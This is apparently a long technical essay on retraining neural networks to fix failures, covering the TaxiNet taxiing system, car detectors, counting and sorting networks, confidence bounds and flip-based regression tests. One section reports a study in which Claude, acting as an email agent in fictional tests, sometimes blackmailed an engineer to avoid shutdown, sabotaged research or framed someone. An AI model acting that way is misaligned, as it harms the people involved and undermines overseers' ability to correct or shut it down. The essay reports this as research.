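The original network's low scores are partly a product of how Dreossi and colleagues chose the test. Every image is there because that network failed on it. Another network trained on the same 1,500 images from a different random start would fail on some of them and pass others, and its own new failures would be missing from the test. Let π(*m*) be the probability that a network trained on the original data fails on scene *m*. On the first network's failures, a second such network would have an expected failure rate of

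E[π²] / E[π]

where E is the average over all scenes. This is below 100% unless every scene either always or never causes a failure. If half of the first network's failures are scenes that defeat every such network and the other half are scenes that defeat one network in ten, the second network fails on only 55% of them. Retraining would seem to have repaired 45% of the failures without a single new image.

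The experiment therefore needs a control network, retrained on unchanged data. Dreossi and colleagues report none, but the network trained with cropped and blurred images is a rough substitute, because it was also retrained and saw no new scenes. Its precision rose by almost 6 points, which includes any benefit from retraining. Subtracting this from the gain with new failures leaves about 7 to 10 points that retraining alone doesn't explain, unless the cropping and blurring did harm. Some of this remainder may come from longer training, because every network made 65 passes through its data, and those with 750 extra images therefore trained for 50% more steps than the original.

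A recent driving study shows how much a control can change the conclusion. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a network to make turns at junctions, then tried to repair the turns it still failed. They pushed the simulated car off its line at junctions, labelled the way back, and drew a quarter of each training batch from these examples. The retrained network handled 23 of 27 turns with such a push, while a control trained for as many steps on unchanged data handled 14. But on turns without a push, the retrained network did not beat the control in any of three simulators, and in one it passed 17 percentage points fewer turns.

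In a second version, Gao and colleagues also shifted the route that the network received as input. None of the repairs clearly outperformed the full-length control, which was trained without new data. In one simulator, two networks repaired with shifted routes passed 8 and 9 percentage points more turns than their starting networks, but the control also gained 5 points over its own starting network. It passed 9 points more turns than a control trained for half as long. The full-length control was a single training run, so the repairs may still have had a small effect.

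### Repeating the search

Dreossi and colleagues also repeated the cycle. In each round, they searched for failures of the current best network and trained four new networks, adding failures equal to 8%, 17%, 35% or 50% of the existing training set. The new failures' share α in the mixture formula was therefore between 7% and 33%. The table shows the precision of the best network from each round.

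| Network | Ordinary test (%) | Round 1 failures (%) | Round 2 failures (%) | Round 3 failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.5 | 69.6 | – | – |
| After round 1 (17% added) | 98.8 | 82.0 | 59.2 | – |
| After round 2 (50% added) | 99.0 | 86.5 | 82.2 | 53.1 |
| After round 3 (17% added) | 99.7 | 83.8 | 81.0 | 87.9 |

Each network does worst on the failures collected from it, and its successor does much better on them, as expected given the bias. The ordinary test is more informative because nobody chose its images for being failures. On that test, precision rose by 1.2 points and recall by 1.3 over three rounds, eliminating most of the few remaining errors. Again, part of the improvement could come from more data of any kind and more training.

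No share was best throughout. In the third round, adding 17% gave 83.8% precision on the first round's failures, while the other three shares gave only 71% to 75%, even though those older failures were still in the training set. Because precision jumped this much between neighbouring shares, the differences probably come more from variation between training runs than from the share itself.

The three searches took about 6, 14 and 26 hours, and Dreossi and colleagues stopped the fourth after more than 50 hours. They treat the growing difficulty of finding failures as an informal measure of confidence in the network. The longer searches suggest that failures were becoming rarer under uniform random sampling, but a different sampler, or a search over a wider parameter space, might still find them quickly.

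### TaxiNet: keeping an aircraft on the centreline

In the most complete published example of the whole procedure, *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) searched for failures in TaxiNet, an experimental system from Boeing, and retrained it. A neural network takes each picture from a forward-facing camera on the right wing and estimates how far the aircraft is from the runway's centreline and how far its heading differs from the runway's direction. A handwritten controller uses the two estimates to steer.

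Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. To get more varied tests, Fremont and colleagues let it start up to 8 metres away and adapted the requirement. Within 10 seconds the aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the line, and then stay there until the end of a 30-second run. Each run also received a score, ρ, that shows how well it met the requirement. If d(t) is the distance from the line at time t,

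ρ = max over t₀ ≤ 10 s of [ min over t ≥ t₀ of (1.5 − d(t)) ]

A positive score means success, and a score of −30 means the aircraft strayed about 30 metres too far. A graded score helps a search because it distinguishes a narrow margin from a wide one.

The tests varied six parameters: two for the starting position, and one each for the heading, the type of cloud, the amount of rain and the time of day. A Scenic program sampled the starting point from anywhere along 2,000 metres of runway, the heading from within 30 degrees of the runway's direction, and the time from between 6 am and 6 pm. The tests ran in the flight simulator X-Plane. Boeing did not at first tell the Berkeley team which images it had used for training, so the team had no hint of where the gaps in the training data might be.

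TaxiNet met the requirement in only 55% of more than 4,000 random runs, and in 9.1% it left the runway altogether. When Fremont and colleagues replaced the network's estimates with the true values, every failing run they checked succeeded, so the fault was in the network, not the controller.

Plotting the scores against each parameter revealed several problems. TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning. It veered off the runway when it started between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along, where another runway crosses and hides the centreline and edge markings. Under a clear sky, it also scored poorly between 2 and 3 pm, and its scores fluctuated through the afternoon. This was harder to explain, because the runway was bright and TaxiNet did very well at noon.

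Comparing the pictures suggested that the aircraft's own shadow was the cause. Shortly after noon, the shadow enters the camera's view and then moves across it, and clouds make the shadow much fainter. Fremont and colleagues tested this by running the same clear-sky scenario over a range of times, first normally and then with shadows switched off in the simulator. Without shadows, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. This diagnosis is stronger than the one for the pinkish-grey Dominator because the test removed the suspected cause and left the rest of the scene unchanged.

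### Retraining TaxiNet

For the first repair, Fremont and colleagues did not use the diagnosis. They drew a new training set of the original size from their generic program and trained a new network on it. The new network met the requirement in 82% of runs. When the scenes came from a Halton sequence, it did so in 83%, and the share of runs that left the runway fell from 3.9% to 0.6%. Performance was now consistent across the day and for every type of cloud, so the shadow failure had disappeared even though no one had built a family of shadow scenes. The original training set had evidently lacked variety, which the broader new data provided.

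The network still had trouble at the crossing and some difficulty at the start of the runway, so Fremont and colleagues drew a third training set of the same size that over-represented both places.

| Starting point along the runway | Generic probability | New probability | Change in density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–400 m | 0.20 | 0.35 | × 1.75 |
| 400–1,200 m | 0.40 | 0.10 | × 0.25 |
| 1,200–1,600 m | 0.20 | 0.50 | × 2.5 |
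| 1,600–2,000 m | 0.20 | 0.05 | × 0.25 |

This is a drastic change. The stretches that lose data keep a quarter of their former density, so 1 − α = 0.25 and α is 75%. The family places 60% of its scenes around the crossing and 40% at the start. In the overlapping-car experiments, α never went above 30%.

The network trained on this set met the requirement in 86% of runs, 3 points more than the Halton network. Near the crossing it rarely left the runway but still typically strayed by several metres, and over the rest of the runway it performed worse than the two generic networks. The tests still drew starting points evenly, so 40% of them fell in the two favoured stretches. If the success rate did not rise elsewhere, it must have risen by an average of at least 7.5 points on those stretches to produce the overall gain. With about 4,000 runs per network, the gain is unlikely to be due to chance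 in the tests, though another training run might have given a different figure.

### Learning the family by cross-entropy sampling

Fremont and colleagues wrote those probabilities by hand, but they also showed that a sampler can find the difficult stretches. Cross-entropy sampling starts from the generic distribution, runs a batch of tests and selects the runs with the worst scores. It then looks for the distribution *g* that best fits the selected scenes, which is the one that minimises

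−Σ log g(mᵢ)

over those scenes mᵢ. If *g* divides the runway into sections, the solution is simply the share of the selected scenes that lie in each section. The sampler moves its probabilities towards these shares, draws another batch and repeats.

After about 1,200 runs of the generic network, the sampler favoured the starting points with the worst scores. It gave 79% of the probability to those between 1,400 and 1,600 metres, 16% to those between 1,200 and 1,400, 5% to the first 200 metres, and about 1% to everything else. This is an excellent search result, but it would make a very narrow training set, since 70% of the runway would supply only about 1% of the examples.

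### The same remedy with the opposite result

In another test of targeted data, described in an appendix to the study, Fremont and colleagues enlarged the generic network's training and validation sets by 20% with one of three kinds of image. They then trained the network for 20 more passes.

| Added images | Runs that met the requirement |
|---|---|
| None (before further training) | 82% |
| More generic images | 85% |
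| Images from the learned failure distribution | 82% |
| Images from the crossing, 1,350–1,550 m | 73% |

The first addition, the control, did best. Adding crossing images left the network 12 points behind the control and 9 points worse than before. However, the earlier set with extra crossing images had produced the best network of all.

The amount of emphasis cannot explain the disagreement, because the 200 metres around the crossing supplied 25% of the images in both the enlarged set and the hand-written distribution. They had supplied 10% of the generic images, and enlarging that set by 20% gave the new images a share of one sixth, which brought the total to 5/6 × 10% + 1/6 = 25%. The rest of the runway kept all its images in the continued training and lost only a sixth of its share, while most of it lost three quarters of its share in the hand-written distribution.

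If the crossing hides both the centreline and the edge markings, some pictures may not contain enough information to work out the aircraft's position. The network could then fit them only by memorising details, which might make its estimates elsewhere worse. This would explain why the aircraft still strayed at the crossing after 2.5 times as much training there, but not why only one of the two experiments did harm, since both used the same share of these pictures.

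The hand-written distribution also emphasised the start of the runway and the approach to the crossing, where the markings are easier to see, which may explain some of its success. It kept the generic validation set, whereas the continued training used a validation set with the same emphasis as its training data. If Fremont and colleagues used validation results to decide which version of the network to keep, they may therefore have favoured one that did well at the crossing and badly elsewhere.

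The third difference is the starting point. A network that continues from trained weights already fits the old images, so new images with a high loss dominate the first steps. Continuing is not harmful in itself, since the control improved by 3 points. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (Luo, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared training in several rounds with a single stage on the same data, for a driving network that has to avoid pedestrians who step out from behind a parked vehicle. After equal numbers of steps, the collision-free rate was 69.1% with several rounds and 69.5% with a single stage. But that comparison spread its new scenes evenly over the difficulty levels, so it is weak evidence about a narrow addition like the crossing images.

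Chance may also have played a large part. The TaxiNet results don't include a measure of variation between training runs, and a steering system can magnify small differences because each error changes what the camera sees next. Luo and colleagues found an extreme case of this gap between performance on single predictions and on whole drives. After they retrained a network called AutoVLA, the paths it planned from fixed viewpoints were collision-free 58% of the time, up from 26%. Yet when it drove itself in simulation, it hit the pedestrian in 75% of runs, up from 36%. Further training on its own driving reduced that rate to 12%.

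Most of this could be settled by training on each set of images, both from scratch and from the generic network, and repeating each of the four combinations several times. Until someone does that, the TaxiNet results favour broad data. New generic images accounted for 27 of the 31 points of improvement between the original network and the best one. More generic images and further training then brought the success rate to 85%, one point short of the best targeted result. Fremont and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about continued training, which never did better than training on a larger set made from scratch.

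### Targeted and generic data in recent comparisons

Two studies from late 2026 also found no advantage in targeting. In *Synthetic Augmentation for Data-Scarce Object Detection*, Félix, Dehban and Ventura (2026) started with 200 real images from each of six data sets and added 50, 100 or 200 generated ones. They compared four ways of choosing what to generate. They measured performance by mean average precision (mean AP), which averages over object classes and over several thresholds for how closely a predicted box must match the true one.

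| How the images were chosen | Average change in mean AP | Comparisons with a gain |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.029 | 11 of 18 |
| To fill gaps in object size, shape and position | +0.024 | 12 of 18 |
| By a quota for each class | +0.010 | 11 of 18 |
| To fill gaps, favouring classes the detector handled badly | +0.010 | 9 of 18 |

The only method that used the detector's errors ranked last. The ranking is uncertain, because on one data set the results varied between training runs by more than ten times the largest average gain. The method also had information only about which classes were weak, not about the conditions that made the detector fail.

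Adding more images did not reliably help either. With the gap-filling method, the gain on MRI scans was 0.179 with 50 generated images, 0.078 with 100 and 0.147 with 200. Results on road traffic got worse with every number of images tested, and the largest number produced the biggest drop.

Dobhal and Singh (2026), in *Concentration, Not Uncertainty*, examined why targeting might fail, using networks that trace the outlines of camouflaged animals. They divided unlabelled photographs into 75 clusters, measured how uncertain the network was about each, and added 1,000 generated images, most of them resembling the uncertain clusters. With eight training runs per method, the score was 0.0024 higher than with 1,000 random images, and all the networks scored around 0.70. They had decided in advance to disregard any gap smaller than twice the variation between runs, which was 0.0069.

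Unlike a random set, a targeted set concentrates on a few kinds of image and selects those kinds deliberately. Dobhal and Singh separated the two effects by keeping the uneven quotas but reassigning them to other clusters. Reversing the order, so that most images went to the clusters where the network was most confident, did no measurable harm. On one of their two networks, concentration improved the accuracy of the outlines, but the reversed quotas improved it by almost as much. Assigning the quotas by the network's true test errors, which would be unavailable in practice, did not help either. The TaxiNet work had no such control, which would use the same uneven probabilities but move the peak from the crossing to an ordinary stretch of runway.

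Part of the reason is that differences between the clusters accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in error, so moving images from one cluster to another could not address the rest. The generator was also limited, because it painted new backgrounds around existing animals and never produced a new animal. Targeting needs groups with very different failure rates and a generator that can supply what the network lacks.

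The pedestrian scenes of Luo and colleagues probably come closer to meeting both conditions. They inserted a parked vehicle and a pedestrian into reconstructions of real streets, and sorted the scenes into four groups by the time left before a collision when the pedestrian comes into view. After each round of training, they measured the failure rate *m*(*b*) in every group *b* and set its share of the next round's new scenes to

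max(m(b), ε) / Σ max(m(b′), ε)

where the sum runs over all the groups and the small number ε guarantees every group some scenes. Failure rates of 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%, for example, would give shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. They mixed these scenes with ordinary driving data according to the formula at the start of this section.

All the variants started from the same network after the first round and trained for the same number of steps. The final collision-free rate was 75.1% when shares were updated after every round, 72.3% when they were fixed after the first round, and about 69% with equal shares or random sampling. The comparison is well designed, but the 200 test scenes come from only 20 streets, so the 6-point advantage over equal shares or random sampling is uncertain. The comparison also covers only how to divide the new scenes within a family. Every variant trained on hidden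 pedestrians, so the result does not show that training on such scenes is better than training on more ordinary driving.

Their family also included a twin for every dangerous scene, with the same street and parked vehicle but no pedestrian. When Luo and colleagues left the twins out of the training data, the collision-free rate rose sharply to 94.4%, but the network's forward progress in scenes without a pedestrian fell from 0.67 to 0.22, on a scale where 1 is normal. It had learned to slow down for parked vehicles whether or not anyone stepped out. The twins serve the same purpose as the negative examples that Forge writes for language models. If the test had included only dangerous scenes, the network trained without twins would have looked better.

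## Checking that the fix reaches neighbouring conditions

As the missing twins show, a network can look repaired or damaged depending on which scenes are in the test. An engineer therefore has to test it on scenes increasingly different from the original failure, starting with the failing image and ending with the full range of scenes it processes in use.

### Five rings of tests

The invented detector used earlier to set a distance limit can serve again. It failed on 40% of scenes with a car within 10 metres, on 8.3% of scenes with the nearest car between 10 and 15 metres away, and on 5% of all scenes. Suppose an engineer retrains it on a family of cars within 10 metres and leaves the model, colour and road free to vary. The tests form five rings around the failure:

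| Ring | Test scenes | What frequent failures there would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Original failure | The failing image | Retraining has not fixed even the known case |
| Family | New scenes with a car within 10 m | The network has fitted the training images and not the condition |
| Border | Nearest car 10 to 15 m away, or a car model left out of retraining | The fix stops at the limits the engineer happened to choose |
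| Other setting | Cars 25 m away, through a long lens that makes them look as large as cars within 10 m | The fix depends on incidental features of the family, or the diagnosis is wrong |
| Generic | Random scenes at all distances | The repair has harmed other scenes |

Success on the original image shows very little by itself, but success on new scenes from the family shows that the fix covers the condition as the engineer described it. Scenes at the border and in the other setting test whether that description was too narrow. The long lens, for example, separates the car's distance from its size in the picture, two possible causes that always occur together in the family.

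The next table gives invented failure rates for the old network, a control retrained on the same number of extra generic scenes, and two possible results of the repair.

| Ring | Old network | Control | Repair A | Repair B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 40% | 34% | 4% | 4% |
| Border | 8.3% | 7% | 3% | 8% |
| Other setting | 35% | 30% | 9% | 33% |
| Generic | 5% | 4.4% | 1.5% | 2.1% |

Repairs A and B do equally well on the family. On 400 generic scenes, A would fail about six times and B about eight, a difference that chance could easily produce. Only the tests at the border and with the long lens show that B has learned something much narrower, perhaps a response to how the road looks around a car that near.

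The engineer should first run the old network on every ring. If it failed on only 5% of the long-lens scenes, there would be little to repair there, and a good score after the fix would not be evidence that the fix worked. That low failure rate would still suggest that apparent size is not the cause. The control shows how much the network improves from extra data and training without the family. Drawing fresh scenes at random avoids most of the bias that comes from testing on old failures.

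The border should also include scenes where the right answer changes, such as a close car with two others beside it. A network that learned to draw a single box whenever a car is close would produce no extra boxes, but it would miss the other two cars. Measuring recall on such scenes would reveal the mistake.

Some published work comes close to this design. *Data-Centric Debugging* (2022) splits the observed failures into two sets, one to guide the collection of new data and one to evaluate the result. In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022), people found groups of images that a classifier got wrong and retrained it on the failures. Accuracy on 50 held-out images from each group rose by 18.6 percentage points on average. Accuracy held steady on comparison groups that nobody had tried to fix and on ImageNet, the general collection the classifier was built for. On five collections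 of unusual images, such as sketches, it rose from 78% to 84%. Those collections differ from ImageNet in many ways at once, so they don't test conditions just outside each group.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose the retrained network makes no mistakes on 150 new scenes from the family. If its true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − p)ⁿ

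with n = 150. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the largest failure rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 150 scenes, this limit is 2%. One failure among the 150 would raise it to 3.1%, and three would raise it to 5.1%. The rule has long been used in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who report no complications in a series of more than 30 patients.

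A clean result on 150 scenes is therefore very strong evidence that the failure rate is no longer 40%, and weak evidence about how close to zero it is. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, puts a number on the weakness by comparing how probable the clean result is under two failure rates:

[(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

With p₁ = 1% and p₀ = 0.5%, the ratio is 0.47 after 150 clean tests, so the odds favouring the lower rate over the higher one only about double. Increasing those odds tenfold takes 458 clean tests.

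An engineer who wants to show that all five rings meet their limits at once needs a stricter test for each ring. Patel and Jung (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* that the permitted chance of error has to be divided among the claims. Allowing each of the five rings a 1% chance of error raises the upper bound on its failure rate from 3/n to about 4.6/n, so 150 scenes without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of about 3%.

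Independent tests are easy to get in a simulator, where a Scenic program draws each scene separately. Neighbouring frames of a recorded drive are not independent, because they show the same cars on the same road. Patel and Jung studied networks that detect cars in laser scans, using two public data sets. They checked 240 times whether a limit on wrong detections that held in one condition also held in another. 168 of these checks gave a clear answer when they counted every frame as an independent test, but only five did when they counted each continuous recording as one test. Showing that an error rate is below 1% takes at least 299 independent tests, even if none of them finds an error, or 368 at the stricter confidence level that Patel and Jung use for their final check. One of the data sets has 6,019 frames, but they come from only 150 recordings.

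### The bound stops where the sampling stops

The 2% also applies only to the mixture of scenes the engineer sampled. If the family draws uniformly from 13 car models, as Fremont and colleagues' scenarios did, 150 scenes contain about 12 Dominators, the model in the original failure. Even if all 12 pass, the failure rate on that model could still be as high as 22%. The overall rate is an average, so it can be low even when the rate on a rare kind of scene is high. An engineer worried about one kind of scene should generate 150 scenes of that kind alone.

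The bound gives no guarantee for conditions outside the family. Patel and Jung found that, on one data set, 34% of the detections at close range were wrong, compared with 76% of those further away. They then set a threshold for discarding uncertain detections, so that no more than 10% of the remaining ones would be wrong on average. When they chose the threshold on near cars and applied it to far ones, the error usually exceeded the limit for at least one of their two measures of uncertainty. The same happened when they moved from clear weather to rain. The limit held when they moved from far to near or from rain to clear weather. These comparisons count frames, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. They suggest that a border test is most informative on the side where the task gets harder. For the close-car family, that might mean testing in rain or at dusk as well as at greater distances.

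### One network or a method of repair

All of this applies to one finished network. Testing the repair method itself means retraining several networks, and because training runs are few, the same arithmetic gives a much looser bound. If five out of five retrained networks pass, the share of runs that would fail could still be as high as 45%. Lowering that bound to 5% would take 59 runs without a failure.

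Networks trained in the same way can do equally well on ordinary tests but behave very differently in conditions those tests leave out. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports this for image recognition, medical imaging, health records and language, in networks that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed that sets their starting weights.

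Le and Cao (2026) give an extreme example in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*. They trained ten networks to read handwritten digits, stopping each one when it reached 99.4% accuracy. For 100 images per network, they tried to prove that no change to the pixels below a certain size could alter the answer. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points across networks, while the share of images with a proof averaged 54% and had a standard deviation of 29 points. Small pixel changes aren't the neighbouring conditions that matter for the close car, but the result makes it hard to trust a single run in any outer ring.

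Choosing the best run does not reliably solve the problem. Le and Cao split their 100 images into halves and checked whether the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. The correlation between the halves was at least 0.97 for digits, but as low as 0.31 for photographs of frost on Mars. A network picked for its score on one set of border scenes therefore needs to be checked on a second set.

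Repeated retraining runs can also give different results inside the family. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, planted flaws in 18 small networks that screen radiotherapy plans, for example by hiding from the training data any case where one rule alone should raise an alarm. They then retrained each network five times on 200,000 correctly labelled cases that included the hidden ones. With a quick method that used a constant step size, every run met their standard for a repair, an error of at most 5% in the flawed region. But 28 of the 90 runs left an error above 0.01% there, and the worst left 4%. An engineer who retrained only once could have reported either a nearly perfect repair or a mediocre one.

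### When every input can be checked

Lee and colleagues' counting networks need no such bounds, because a computer can run all 335,922 possible inputs. This makes them useful for seeing what testing each ring would have shown.

Before the repair, one network failed on 42 inputs, or 0.0125% of the total. An engineer drawing inputs uniformly at random would need about 24,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding a failure. All 42 failures were among the 222 inputs that contain a symbol occurring six or seven times. The network failed on 36 of the 216 inputs with six occurrences and on all six with seven. That is 19% of the family, so 15 random tests from it would give the same chance of finding a failure.

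After retraining, all five networks were right on every input of up to seven symbols. Those inputs covered the original failure, the family, the generic ring and every neighbouring count from one to five. Longer sequences may still fail. The networks take their possible answers from the training data, so they presumably cannot answer "eight" and would fail in the original way on a sequence with eight copies of one symbol.

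The sorting networks show what samples can miss. Besides the attempts described earlier, Lee and colleagues tried making 30% of the training data follow a pattern common among the remaining failures, in which one value appears three or four times and every other value appears once. They again counted the failures among all 19,530 possible inputs.

| Training data for sorting | Failures in each of five networks | Average |
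|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13, 9, 4, 9, 20 | 11.0 |
| 30% patterned on remaining failures | 13, 15, 51, 22, 67 | 33.6 |
| 15% high-count sequences | 262, 85, 62, 31, 67 | 101.4 |
| 30% high-count sequences | 579, 128, 397, 29, 16 | 229.8 |

Copying the pattern of the failures tripled the average number of failures, and none of the five networks improved. Some still failed on sequences of identical symbols, the kind of input that had started the investigation. A test on 150 random inputs would probably have missed these failures, because with an average of 33.6 failures among 19,530 inputs, the chance of drawing none of them is about 77%.

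The sorting results probably differed from the counting results because the new counting examples filled one specific gap, whereas Lee and colleagues found no single missing kind of input behind the sorting failures.

Out of about 30 attempts with different data and seeds, one produced a sorting network with no failures. Because the check was exhaustive, that network is known to sort every permitted sequence, even if its training was lucky. A test on a random sample would not justify the same confidence. If 30 networks each failed on 2% of inputs, and each was tested on its own random sample of 150, there would be roughly a three-in-four chance that at least one would pass without an error. With either kind of test, one success in about 30 attempts is poor evidence for the method.

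### Training a language model on someone else's dilemmas

With language models the rings are harder to draw, since no one can measure how far one written situation is from another. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the most interesting attempt to reach a distant ring, in which the AI company Anthropic tried to repair a fault in its model Claude. In fictional scenarios where Claude worked as an agent with access to a company's email, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Across three tests, covering blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option an average of 22% of the time.

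They first generated thousands of similar scenarios, kept the responses in which the model declined the harmful option, and trained on those. In other versions, they generated the responses with added instructions that led the model to discuss its values and its reasons for declining, then removed the instructions before training. A very different training set contained only conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. The amounts are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

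| Training data | Amount (million tokens) | Harmful option taken |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, model declines | 30 | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, model declines and gives reasons | 30 | 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 | About 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 | About 1% |

The last two rows show the same rate but are different kinds of evidence. For the model trained on similar scenarios, the three tests are new samples from the same family. The model trained on advice now has to act, with tools, in a dilemma of its own. That is a different setting from its training, so its drop from 22% to 1% shows impressive transfer.

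Kutasov and colleagues also ran a separate automated audit, which looks for many other kinds of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice did best on the audit's overall measure. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the work, states that training on scenarios like the test did not help. This training was like repair B in the close-car example. It also made the remaining problem harder for Anthropic to notice, because the test that had revealed the fault now showed almost no misbehaviour.

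Nearly all of Claude's earlier safety training consisted of chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that in an unfamiliar situation, the model fell back on what it had learned from fiction about how AIs behave. Two of their experiments support this. In a version of the sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. And when the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to ordinary safety chats, scores on the three tests improved faster, even though the tools were of no use in those chats. If the cause was a general gap in training, a family of blackmail scenes was too narrow to fix it.

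### How broad to make the family

The comparison does not show that a broader family is better, because the two kinds of training data differed in more than their subject.

After writing each piece of advice, Claude reviewed it against Anthropic's written principles for the model's behaviour and revised it to fit them better. When Kutasov and colleagues left out only this revision, the model trained on advice took the harmful option 19% of the time, barely less often than with no further training. The unrevised advice had still been written with extra instructions to follow the principles, so the closest match among the similar scenarios is the set with reasons, which also used extra instructions and no revision. Training on that set brought the rate down to 3%. The similar scenarios therefore did much better in this comparison, though there was ten times as much of that data and the instructions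 were not identical.

So the quality of the responses accounts for most of the success on the three tests. It may also account for the better audit result, since the advice was the only data with the rewriting step. Training two more models would help separate the effect of response quality from that of breadth, one on 3 million tokens of similar scenarios with responses rewritten the same way, and the other on the advice without rewriting. If the first did as well on the audit as the original advice model, breadth would have contributed little.

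The comparison between released models is also confounded. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios like the test, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The two models differ in many ways besides that training. Kutasov and colleagues also say they can't rule out harmful behaviour that none of their tests detect.

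The experiment supports the more limited advice to make the family as broad as the cause and to test whether the cause is broader than it first appears. A family much broader than the cause is hardly different from generic data, as the 25-metre family showed. For counting, a narrow family was enough because the gap was narrow.

The engineer can use the rings to decide how to change the family. If the failure rate jumps just beyond 10 metres, as with repair B, the family should extend further. If it stays low there but is high through the long lens, more distance will not help, and the family needs different cameras. Conditions added to the family can no longer test whether the fix reaches beyond it. If the engineer extends the family to 15 metres, for example, the border test has to move to cars between 15 and 20 metres away.

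## Checking what the retraining broke

The broadest set of tests covers every kind of scene, and engineers usually combine its results into one average. That average can rise even when the network starts failing cases it used to get right. For instance, TaxiNet's best version overall did worse than two earlier versions along most of the runway. To find such failures, an engineer has to run the old and new networks on the same cases and compare the results one by one.

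A case that only the new network gets right is a positive flip, and a case that only the old one got right is a negative flip. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) calls them fixes and breaks. Suppose that among N cases there are f fixes, b breaks and r cases that both networks get right. Then

old accuracy = (r + b) / N and new accuracy = (r + f) / N.

Subtracting the first from the second removes r and leaves

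change in accuracy = f/N − b/N = positive flip rate − negative flip rate.

Suppose the old network gets 800 of 1,000 cases right. If retraining corrects 50 errors (positive flips) and introduces 30 new ones (negative flips), the new network gets 820 right, and accuracy rises by 2 percentage points. A network with 20 positive flips and no negative ones would show the same gain.

Published comparisons contain large hidden losses of this kind. Sheng and Lu compared successive releases of several language models in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026). One update of the Mistral model raised accuracy on a set of competition math problems by 1.8 points, but the new version failed 248 of the 449 problems the old one had solved. Sheng and Lu report this as a flip rate of 55%, because they divide negative flips by the number of cases the old model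 got right. By the same measure, the 30 flips in the example are 3.75%, not 3%, so flip rates from different papers are not always comparable.

### Whether the gain could be chance

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the flips. If retraining made no real difference to accuracy, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

(f − b)² / (f + b) = (50 − 30)² / 80 = 400/80 = 5.0

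which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.025. Fifty or more heads, or fifty or more tails, in 80 tosses would be about that unlikely (the exact figure is 0.033). The exact calculation is better when there are few flips. Eight fixes and one break give p = 0.039, even if the whole test has only 20 cases.

Comparing the two accuracies as if they came from separate tests would miss this. At about 80% accuracy on 1,000 cases, the standard error of the difference would be 1.8 points, so a gain of 2 points would look like noise. Counting flips reduces the standard error to √80/1,000, or 0.9 points. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) used a one-sided version of the test to look for damage in compressed language models. On about 20,000 questions, it detected a drop of 0.3 points.

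The test doesn't measure severity. The 50 fixes could be phantom boxes removed from around distant signs, and the 30 breaks could be newly missed cars. If a missed car does ten times as much harm as a phantom box, the update does six times as much harm as good. A high p-value also doesn't mean that nothing broke. With 50 flips each way, the statistic is zero, but there are 50 new errors.

The total can also hide losses concentrated in one condition. Suppose 13 of the 30 negative flips occur in rain, but only one positive flip does. If negative and positive flips were equally likely, 14 flips would split at least that badly about once in 1,100 tries. Even if the engineer checked ten kinds of weather and picked the worst, the chance of such a result would be below 1%. Kübler and colleagues propose a similar check for the largest drop across several benchmarks, and a pooled test that is better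 at finding a small drop spread over all of them.

### Flips that the new data did not cause

Some flips happen without any retraining. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same language model twice with identical settings, 1.3% of its scores flipped, because tiny rounding differences can change a word in the output and then everything after it. Different hardware or software raised this to as much as 2.8%. So the number of flips alone is a poor measure of damage. Two compressed versions of the model had almost equal flip rates, 8.7% and 9.0%, but only the second had lost accuracy.

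Retraining causes some flips even when the data hasn't changed. In the invented example that showed why old failures make a biased test, a second network trained on the same data got 45% of the first one's failures right. If both networks fail on 5% of all scenes, the second must also fail on 2.25% of scenes that the first got right. In a test of 1,000 cases, that is about 22 or 23 new errors.

To find out how many of the 30 negative flips the family caused, the engineer can compare the repaired network with a control network retrained without the family. Flips that happened by chance still matter, because each is a new error for whoever relied on the old answer. If the control has as many negative flips as the repaired network, changing the family will not help much, and the engineer should look for a way to keep the new network closer to the old one.

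### An early check for side effects

In *A Scenario-Based Functional Testing Approach to Improving DNN Performance*, Zhu, Tran and colleagues (2023) included a search for side effects in their repair procedure. Their network detects coloured traffic cones for an autonomous racing car. They suspected it did badly in poor light and weather, so they edited 100 test photographs to imitate seven conditions, including fog, rain and the blur caused by high speed. They then continued training the network on a tenth of its original images and edited versions of another tenth.

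Mean average precision rose by 1.6 points overall. The separate results were less even:

| Condition | Change in mean AP (points) |
|---|---|
| Bright light | +6.74 |
| Fog | +1.97 |
| Rain | +1.86 |
| Lens flare | +1.39 |
| Darkness | +0.63 |
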